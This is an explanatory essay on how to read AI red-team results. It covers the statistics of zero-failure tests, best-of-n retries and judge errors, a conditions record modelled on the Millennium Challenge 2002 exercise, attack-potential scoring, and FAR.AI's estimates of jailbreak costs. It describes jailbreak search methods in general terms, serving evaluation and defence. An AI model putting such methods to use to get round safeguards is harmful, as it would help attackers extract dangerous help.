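A test that finds no harmful answers is much weaker evidence against a rare harm than against a common one. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose that an unsafe model would answer 0.1% of such prompts harmfully and an acceptable one would answer 0.05%. If a model gives no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)<sup>520</sup>, or about 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that only to about 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio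 is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%.

Kaur also calculates that, at the higher pair of rates, getting no harmful answers is 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as getting exactly one. Kaur acknowledges that both results favor the lower rate, since among 520 prompts the unsafe model should give about five harmful answers and the acceptable model two or three. But one harmful answer also proves that the model can produce harmful output, so the same result can confirm that a failure is possible and make a forecast of how often it will happen more reassuring.

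Testers need many more prompts as harm becomes rarer. One calculation assumes that an unsafe model's harm rate is twice an acceptable model's. If no prompt produces a harmful response, the odds that the model is unsafe halve after 138 prompts at an unsafe rate of 1%, 1,386 at 0.1% and 138,629 at 0.001%. The last figure is above the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a practical limit. These figures also assume that the prompts are roughly independent, which they are not if many are variations on the same template. And getting no harmful responses to one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate among the different prompts that people actually send.

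Kaur proposes using an attacker that better separates good systems from bad ones, rather than a longer list of prompts. If a whole campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign would be about as strong evidence that a system is acceptable as finding no failures on 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. Those percentages are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a real red team achieves them. The example still gives testers a reason to choose a moderately strong attacker when they want to know about ordinary criminals, because an attacker that breaks every system can't show which ones are safer.

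### Realistic or worst-case attackers

Researchers disagree about which attackers to focus on. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want red teams to imitate what real attackers might do. They argue that when a company hosts the model, testers should assume the attacker has a limited number of queries, since the company can fix the weakness or ban the user. They also ask researchers to discuss the "delta", meaning the differences in skill, resources, motivation and setting between the red team and the real threat.

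Red-team scores can mislead because they depend on how many unsuccessful attacks the team also tries. A red team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops can report a model failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 jailbreaks that do not work, the rate drops to 1%, though the model is just as vulnerable.

*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, is more critical of worst-case research. It accepts that attacks built with advanced optimisation methods have a place, but calls their share of the literature "disproportionate" and says researchers have mostly ignored the very common attackers who hold a conversation with the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* raised the same complaint in 2018, before today's chatbots, when it asked anyone studying a set of attack rules for security reasons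 to give at least one real situation that would justify them.

Che and colleagues defend worst-case testing of language models by comparing it to engineering, where engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. The comparison is useful up to a point. A floor that holds ten tonnes will also hold five because loads lie on a single scale, but attackers differ in kind as well as strength. In Che and colleagues' own data, three underlying factors were needed to explain 89% of the variation in how well eleven attacks worked. That is few enough for the results of one attack to be informative about others, but too many to rank attacks on a single scale of strength.

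Rando and colleagues give another reason to study the worst case. In 2025 they accepted that newer models were generally harder to attack, but they saw hardly any improvement against the most determined attackers and thought rare successes would matter more as models became more capable. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models in 2026, which suggests that the hardest attacks now take more effort, at least with its method. Rare successes still matter, because one detailed answer about a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of rude answers.

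Much of this dispute arises because the two sides want to support different claims. Wang and colleagues mostly want something close to a forecast of what attackers will do to a product, and an unlimited query budget distorts that forecast. Che and colleagues want cautious estimates of the worst a model could do, and a realistic limit on queries would only weaken a test meant to establish that bound. Carlini and colleagues had already said that a study's purpose should determine its method, so a test of a spam filter against outsiders will look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. Wang and colleagues also concede that white-box attacks can help developers strengthen a model that the public will reach only through a company's servers.

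The remaining disagreement is about priorities, and the critics seem to be right on one point. Optimisation programs typically produce strings of gibberish that few real attackers would use, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks. So these programs represent neither realistic attacks nor the worst case. They can be useful for comparisons that are easy to run and repeat, but someone who wants a forecast or a bound should usually add skilled human attackers who are allowed to hold long conversations.

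For open-weight models, a test with realistic attacks and a test with the strongest attacks are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues count retraining such a model as realistic, and retraining is also among the strongest attacks that Che and colleagues tried. According to Che and colleagues, the red-teaming Meta reported doing before it released the open-weight models Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks of this kind. The testers therefore gave their attacker less power than any member of the public would have after the release.

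## Recording every advantage and handicap in the test

Readers need to know what the testers gave each side and what they withheld to tell which claim a test supports. A conditions record is a table that lists every advantage and handicap and how each affects what readers can conclude. A retired American general wrote something similar in 2002, after the organisers of a military exercise overruled his victory.

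### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that mixed computer simulation with live forces. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with the help of better information. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue faced a regional enemy called Red. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played Red's commander.

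Within days, Red struck first, attacking from commercial ships and by other unconventional means. It defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes. The exercise's controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. The exercise continued for about two more weeks and ended in a Blue victory.

Van Riper told the press that the exercise was "rigged". He set out his reasons in a secret memo dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. The Pentagon released part of the memo in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it.

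For each constraint or modelling error, Van Riper described what happened and gave the controllers' reason if he knew it. He then rated how much it would affect an assessment of the concepts, on a scale from minimal to very significant. He called the ratings subjective.

| What happened | The controllers' reason | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for night fighting changed twice in two days | None recorded | Minimal |
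| The simulated news media mostly repeated Blue's account | None recorded | Minor |
| Red could not attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue had no chance to revise its orders during that period | Moderate |
| Red could not begin significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | There were too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | They did not suit the character Van Riper was playing, and Blue's response would have needed a higher security classification | Significant |
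| From 29 July the controllers directed Red's forces themselves | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and the simulation had to match live events | Very significant |

The controllers called the night hours "non-experimental". Under the last version of the rules, Red could not start a fight at night but Blue could. Van Riper wanted analysts to discard the results of the night fighting.

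He gave similar advice about missile defence. Blue shot down Red's ballistic missiles partly with naval interceptors that would not have existed at the scenario's date, since the first 50 were due a year later, in 2008. By his count, Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have had. He wrote that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from that success. The error invalidated the claim that Blue's missile defence worked, but he did not use it to dismiss the rest of the exercise.

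The ship losses were a larger problem. An experienced naval officer had worked out the damage from the simulation's results, but the controllers replaced those losses with a figure based on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". According to Van Riper, they made similar adjustments to air and land forces until the exercise ended.

When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four disputed islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Van Riper thought this one decision had a moderate effect, but he rated the cumulative effect of the scripting as very significant. The controllers also gave Blue the location of Red's commander each day until his planned death on 9 August, because Blue never found him in the simulation.

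### The command's reasons and Red's lucky breaks

Joint Forces Command had practical reasons for restarting the game. Live units were waiting to carry out an airborne drop and a landing, and the simulation had to produce a situation that allowed both. One controller explained in a message that Blue was "up against a real world event". The game was also limited because its computers were doing real work at the same time and government staff had their regular jobs to do.

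These are good reasons for continuing an exercise, and troops who have travelled to practise a landing should get to practise it. But the landing isn't evidence that the concept works, because the controllers had removed the enemy who might have stopped it. Van Riper concluded that the command could present the exercise only as training that might have helped develop some procedures.

Some of Red's success also came from a fault in the linked simulations, which prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from Red's aircraft. Examiners found the fault after the attack on the fleet. The naval officer rescored the battle without any hits from Red's air-launched missiles, which would have saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This correction favoured Blue, because it assumed that Blue would have stopped every one of those missiles, but Blue still lost badly.

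Van Riper also admitted that Red may have been too strong later. He offered three explanations for Blue's shortage of troops at the islands: Blue's planning method may have failed, the designers may have made Red too powerful from the start, or the simulation may not have subtracted Red's losses properly. Only a failure of the planning method would count against the concept.

He may have missed another advantage. The ban on attacking Blue's forces in transit deprived Red of mines and early missile attacks, and he recorded it as a handicap. But it also meant a large part of the American fleet was already in the Gulf when play began, which may have made the surprise attack easier. He was listing limits on Red's freedom, so he was unlikely to look for ways those limits had helped him.

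### A record for AI tests

Van Riper's three columns, for the condition, the reason and the effect, suit an AI red-team test well. Two more are worth adding, one for which side the condition helped and one for whether the successful attack used it. If a team received the filter's source code but never opened it, for example, the code did not contribute to the attack's success.

Eleven conditions should appear in every record, even when they were perfectly realistic.

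| Condition | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The limit, the number used and the number before the first success | An attack found on the third try threatens more people than one found on the 30,000th |
| Feedback | Everything the attacker saw after an attempt, such as a filter's score | Real attackers may have to guess why an attempt failed |
| Inside knowledge | Documents and advice the team received, and what it could not see | An attack may depend on a secret that outsiders do not have |
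| Model access | Chat, a developer interface, further training or the weights | A failed attack says little about attackers with deeper access |
| Time | Calendar days and total hours worked | A short test can miss what a patient attacker would find |
| Expertise | The number of people, their fields and their experience with this system | Few criminals may have the same skills |
| Money | Fees, computing costs and the cost of tools built beforehand | A price per attack can leave out most of the expense |
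| Immunity from bans | Whether the developer suspended bans, and how many it would have imposed | Losing accounts can slow an attacker down or stop the attack |
| Defences switched off | Each missing filter, monitor or other safeguard | Nobody can judge a defence that was not running |
| Missing human responders | Who would normally notice an attack, and how quickly they would act | An attack that takes days gives people time to intervene |
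| Instructions to the testers | The full text and every later change | A team seldom finds what nobody asked it to look for |

Suppose a developer hires a specialist for three weeks to look for a universal jailbreak, and promises not to ban any accounts because the time is so short. If the specialist finds a jailbreak, the promise barely affects the claim that one exists, but it greatly affects a forecast of how often criminals will find one. The record therefore needs a separate rating of the promise's effect on each claim the developer wants to make.

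The testers should write down those claims before they start, along with the result that would count against each one. Joint Forces Command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of its concept. This definition did not include rejection as a separate outcome, so almost any result could count as a success.

The record should include realistic conditions because readers will otherwise wonder about them. Van Riper noted that he had no access to Blue's information and that filters removed Blue's true positions from the workstations he used. Without that note, a sceptic could explain Red's surprise attack by supposing that Van Riper had seen where Blue's ships were. An AI tester can similarly write that the attacker saw only what an ordinary customer sees.

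The record should date every change, because if the developer updates a filter halfway through a test, an overall success rate mixes results from two different systems. The attackers and defenders should each fill in the record and leave their disagreements visible, since each side tends to notice its own handicaps. The record should be published with the headline result. Van Riper finished his memo within days of the exercise, but the public couldn't read it until 22 years later.

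### How instructions change what a red team finds

Red-team instructions are easy to leave out of a report because they seem like administrative details. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. Some instructions only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others included a detailed list of harms. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers sorted the differences into thirteen dimensions, including the attackers' incentives and how success is judged. It would be sensible to add rows for both to a conditions record.

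The experiment used instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. A language model rewrote each set to ask for one of physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. The broadest version might name only physical harm, the middle one might name loss of life, and the most specific one might name a particular way of causing it.

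This produced 45 sets of instructions. One AI attacker, using the same method each time, wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and tried each one on five open-weight models. Another AI model judged the answers. The researchers removed failed runs, leaving 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with them, 14.4% without |
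| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with them, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% for broad, 16.1% for middling, 17.3% for specific |

The differences could be much larger for a single model. On GLM-5.2, which had strong safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% when they were more specific. Someone who saw only the specific test would think the model much safer. The gap may be partly because a broad instruction lets the attacker settle for milder requests that a model is more willing to answer.

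The evidence about detail is stronger than the evidence about examples and definitions, because the researchers chose the level of detail and varied it within every set of instructions. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so the seven-point gap between instructions with and without examples could reflect something else about those texts. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target. But no humans took part, and an experienced human might ignore instructions that an AI attacker follows closely.

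Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions the red team received. This is right for comparing two rates. The instructions also matter for bounds, because a team may find few harms in an area simply because nobody told it to look there. But the conclusion is too strong for claims that a weakness exists, since a jailbreak that works is a real weakness whatever the team was told to look for. Where publishing the full instructions would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along their thirteen dimensions instead.

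### Scoring the effort an attack needs

Eleven rows of description are hard to compare with eleven rows from another test. Laboratories that certify security products have the same problem and use a points system. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, laboratories evaluate products against shared rules and member governments recognise the certificates. Evaluators calculate an "attack potential", a measure of the effort needed to create an attack and show that it works.

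The points come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the edition that Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists as current. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, published a new edition of its parallel standard in May 2026, so a laboratory should check which edition governs its certificate.

Evaluators add up an attack's points for five factors. A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with Basic potential could carry out the attack. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A lower score is worse for the product because a weaker attacker could succeed. If an attack that scores 21 succeeds, the product can still claim to resist Moderate attackers, provided no easier attack works, but it cannot claim to resist High ones.

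The specialist's three-week test, with some more invented details, is an example. The developer gives the specialist a design document that it otherwise shares only with partners under a confidentiality agreement. The specialist writes elaborate attack programs. Afterwards, the developer checks its logs and finds that its monitoring would normally have banned 40 accounts during the test.

| Factor | Points available | The invented test | Score |
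|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts in different fields 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | A document shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
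| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) | Three weeks of access and 40 lost accounts | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | Elaborate attack programs | 4 |
| Total | | High | 21 |

The window of opportunity needs some adapting for AI tests. For hardware, evaluators count how many samples of the product an attacker needs, because an attempt may destroy one. They rate fewer than ten samples as easy, fewer than a hundred as moderate, and a hundred or more as difficult. A banned account resembles a destroyed sample, so an attack that gets 40 accounts banned would count as moderate.

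That judgement can change which band the result falls in. An evaluator who took the promise of no bans literally would record access as unlimited and give it 0 points, for a total of 17, which is Moderate. If the monitoring would have banned 120 accounts, the total would be 27, which is Beyond High. The developer can choose between these scores only if somebody recorded how many bans the promise prevented.

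The score should also reflect what the attack needs, which may be less than what the testers supplied. Suppose a second specialist finds the same jailbreak without the design document, in the same time and with the same tools. The knowledge factor then falls to 0 and the total to 18, because the attack didn't need the document and the first score overstated its difficulty.

The Common Criteria score has no separate factor for the number of attempts, but attempts can count through the time they take. In one of its worked examples, an attacker guesses a code of at least four digits. No digit may repeat and runs such as 4567 are forbidden, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after too many failures, which limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the average attack takes about 42 hours. Without the lock, a fast enough machine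 could finish almost at once.

Even this simple case can be disputed. The official answer is 1 point, although the example mentions "easy" access, which should add another point. The example also describes 1 point as below Basic, while the official table starts Basic at 0. Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies.

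### What the score misses

Once the specialist's prompt is on a public forum, a layman can copy it in minutes with an ordinary computer and a single account. If testers score only this reuse, the attack drops from 21 points to 1. The smartcard version of the method, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), gives separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, then adds them. For a jailbreak, the sum would hide the more worrying number, the low score for reuse, so testers should report both scores.

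GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure devices, raises the same problem for connected products, where attacks that spread from one device to many can be catastrophic. It adds that existing scoring does not really deal with attacks made of several parts. Common Criteria also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together.

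Some of the most important entries in an AI test's record don't fit the table's categories. For example, seeing a filter's score after every attempt is neither equipment nor ordinary knowledge of the design. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, concludes that evaluators cannot apply the generic table to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It suggests counting queries to the model and hours of computing time, and distinguishing attackers who can see the model's internals from those who cannot. The planned standard mainly concerns image recognition, though, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed it as under development.

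The basic points also do not account for whether an attack depends on luck, although an evaluator may use luck to justify a different rating. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that works once in fifty tries and one that works every time could receive the same score.

The points also don't measure how much harm an attack would do or whether anyone would attempt it. Common Criteria treats motivation separately and warns that, except in extreme cases, the probability of an attack is hard to derive from it. A developer therefore cannot use a score of 21 to predict how many attacks to expect.

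Finally, adding the factors together hides which of them matters. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the security of machine learning in self-driving cars, keeps four values separate on the grounds that no single value can represent an attacker's effort. The invented specialist scored 21, but so would a layman who spent six months with specialised tools and unlimited access. Keeping the design document secret might stop the specialist but would make no difference to the layman. A strict policy of banning accounts might stop the layman within a week.

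## Reading results from attackers with unlimited attempts

Many red-team tests allow far more attempts than a customer could make before losing an account. A jailbreak that works once in fifty tries is very useful to an attacker who gets a thousand tries but nearly useless to one who gets a single try. Evaluators can often calculate the effect of the extra attempts, so this advantage is easier to correct for than most others.

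### From one try to many

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of failing 392 times in a row is 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 2%, so an attacker with 392 tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

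| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

If each try independently succeeds with a small probability p, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1 ÷ p tries and about a 95% chance in 3 ÷ p tries.

An attacker with unlimited tries will eventually beat any system if the chance of success on each try is above zero, so the number of tries it took is much more informative than the success itself.

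The formula assumes p is the same for every attempt. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will raise p, while a developer who notices the attacker may lower it.

### Comparing unequal numbers of tries

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues reported that their new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two success rates were measured differently. For the new method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 output settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The established method used 500 steps to prepare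 a prompt but got only one answer per request.

A method with a 1% chance of success per try would score about 98% if any of 392 tries can count and 1% if only one try counts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare scoring one method each way to a medical trial that measures survival after two years in one group and after three in the other. They suggest also scoring the established method on its best result from 392 of the prompts it produced along the way.

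They then measured how much the extra tries had contributed by sending the same 100 requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and collecting 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate with one try stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but with the best of 49 tries it rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from the extra tries.

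Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a baseline that any study with repeated tries should include. They took 160 requests that another team had used to compare 17 jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. They got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different automatic judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may mean nothing. But if a jailbreak does no better than repeating the request, the results don't show that it adds anything.

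Many of the requests were harmless, so the 83% does not mean that Llama 2 gave dangerous help that often. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had answered it.

### Why averages mislead

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of complying each time it is asked any of them. The second always complies with one particular request and never with the other 99. With one try per request, the attacker's average success rate is 1% against both models. With 392 tries per request, the attacker will get answers to about 98 requests from the first model and still only one from the second.

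Putting an average p into the formula gives the highest success rate possible with that average. If some requests are easier than others, the true rate is lower, because the attacker wastes tries on requests that have already succeeded or never will.

This explains the odd result with Llama 2. When its wording was fairly predictable, the model had almost no chance of complying with many of the requests. More randomness lowered the chance for many of the easier requests but raised it slightly above zero for more of the hard ones. The average chance hardly changed, but 49 tries can turn a small chance into a large one, as long as it isn't zero.

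Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break "within one attempt". For chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had exactly the average chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 95% against Gemini and 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For an attacker who does not learn, the real figures are probably lower, but the averages do not show how much lower. Testers can provide this information by publishing the share of requests that succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 tries.

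### Errors by the automatic judge

Red teams that collect thousands of answers usually have another AI model judge them. The judge can miss real successes and can also flag harmless answers as successes. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be:

(share of real successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each model, but it reports a success rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second, so the first looks much less safe when the two are equally safe. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures on the first model, but caught 76% and wrongly flagged 16% on the second. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in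 practice. Their judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

Repeated tries produce more false alarms. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If the errors are independent and each request gets 50 tries, the judge will wrongly flag at least one answer for about 64% of the requests. Someone should therefore read at least a sample of the answers counted as successes, especially when one success in many tries is enough to count the whole request as a success.

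### Extrapolating to more tries

A tester who has tried 1,000 prompts may want to know what would happen with 100,000. The formula is enough to estimate this if the attacker will repeat the same prompts. New prompts are harder to account for, because one of them may be far more effective than any the tester tried.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how effective the best of the new prompts will be. They first measure each test prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. Then they take the ten prompts with the highest chances, look at how quickly the chance rises as prompts get rarer, and assume that the trend continues.

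Suppose, for example, that one prompt in 100 has at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then have a chance of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 a chance of about 10<sup>−1.8</sup>, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts might produce no harmful answers, yet an attacker who found the best of 100,000 prompts and tried it 60 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

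Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the best result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

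Even a tenfold error in forecasting the chance of success per try matters a lot over many tries. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast with that error could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%. Over 100 tries, the true chance of at least one success is 63%, but the low forecast implies about 10% and the high one implies near certainty.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether a telltale word appeared. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

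The forecasts also depend on new prompts coming from the same source as the old ones. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts with the same program, which did not learn from the answers, and they did not test what happens when the source changes. Their method therefore models a persistent attacker who never improves. This is reasonable for a large crowd of casual users, but it probably understates what a skilled attacker would achieve.

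*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to estimate the chance that at least one of n new requests will be riskier than some threshold. If one request in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance that 1,000 new requests will include at least one is 63%. This is the repeated-try formula with requests in place of tries.

### Reporting effort

Since almost any system fails eventually, testers can report how much effort the failure took. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI had still broken every model it tried, so a success rate would have stayed at 100% and would not have shown this 42-fold increase.

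The number of hours an attacker needs can also show where a developer has concentrated its defences. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single figure for the whole model would hide this difference. Davies credited the progress to developers' effort and investment, and saw no evidence that it came mainly from models getting smarter.

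It is hard to estimate how long a criminal would need from how long AISI's experts took, though. The experts bring experience and tools from earlier tests, and a different team might take three hours or thirty. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, as long as the team's skills have not changed much. If the team improved over those six months, the real gain in security was larger than 42-fold.

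Computing power is easier to compare between teams. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations that three automated attacks needed against ten small open-weight models. One attack used the target's weights to refine its prompts, one had another AI model rewrite them, and one filled in ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten tries per request.

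The attacks did very different amounts of work per try. On each try, the attack that used the weights tested 128 possible changes to its prompt before asking for an answer, while the template attack only sent a prompt. Against one model without safety training, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every request, but the attack that used the weights needed 6.4 times as much computing as the template attack to reach a 50% success rate.

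| Target | Attack | Success within ten tries | Computing needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Using the weights | 99% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Using the weights | 73% | 400 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 94% | 23 |

The expensive attack cost 20 times as much against the larger model as against the smaller one, but the cheap attack, which uses templates, cost only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest attack that works, in this case the templates, so a developer who reported only the 20-fold increase would be exaggerating the model's security.

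Safety training could also protect against one attack but not another. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training took slightly more effort to break with templates than the ordinary version. But the attack that used the weights succeeded on 67% of requests against it, compared with 36% against the ordinary version.

Counting operations leaves out the attacker's own time, which probably costs more than the computation. For 200 requests, the most compute-intensive attack took at most about ten hours on one graphics card, or three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks that adapt to a defence, and their largest models had about 8 billion parameters. Their method should work for bigger models, but the numbers will differ.

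### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, describes attacks built from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. A candidate first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Candidates that passed both stages were tested on all 72, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal for that model and domain.

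The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cost about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total fees of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. The per-jailbreak costs are averages over everything the search found, so they are not quite what an attacker would pay to find and verify a first jailbreak.

The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also overstated what the $58 bought by describing an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report counts any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

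Timm and colleagues made a second cost estimate for an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it does badly, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred. This estimate, which also accounts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other, was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the eight-request check, the attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

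The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. The announcement listed hacking as the cheapest domain to break on Grok, at $24, but the second estimate put it at $206, the highest of the four domains where the search had found anything. Many of the hacking jailbreaks may have been variations on one idea. The order of the models was more stable. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under all the settings Timm and colleagues used.

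#### Where the search found nothing

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,200. If a fraction f of all possible candidates worked, the chance of finding none among N random ones would be about e<sup>−fN</sup>, which falls to 5% when fN is 3. So after N failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in N candidates work, and that an attacker would have to test at least N ÷ 3 candidates on average to find one that does, or about 333 if N is 1,000. They multiply this number by the cost of testing each candidate, with an allowance for near-copies, to get the bound in dollars.

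The $14,200 is a bound on the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would be lucky enough to find a jailbreak for $1,420 or less.

The bound also depends on how much the testers searched. Ten times as many failed candidates would have raised it about tenfold without making the models any safer. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 bound in biology because the same search also failed against them. The four models may still differ in how secure they are in biology.

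#### What the expert added

The expert red-teamer's candidates produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, compared with 63 and 18 from the random candidates. These counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many candidates. For Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates worked and 6.3% of the random ones did, a 12-fold difference. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. Some news coverage added the two searches together and reported 448 for Grok, a total that depends on how many candidates of each kind FAR.AI happened to test.

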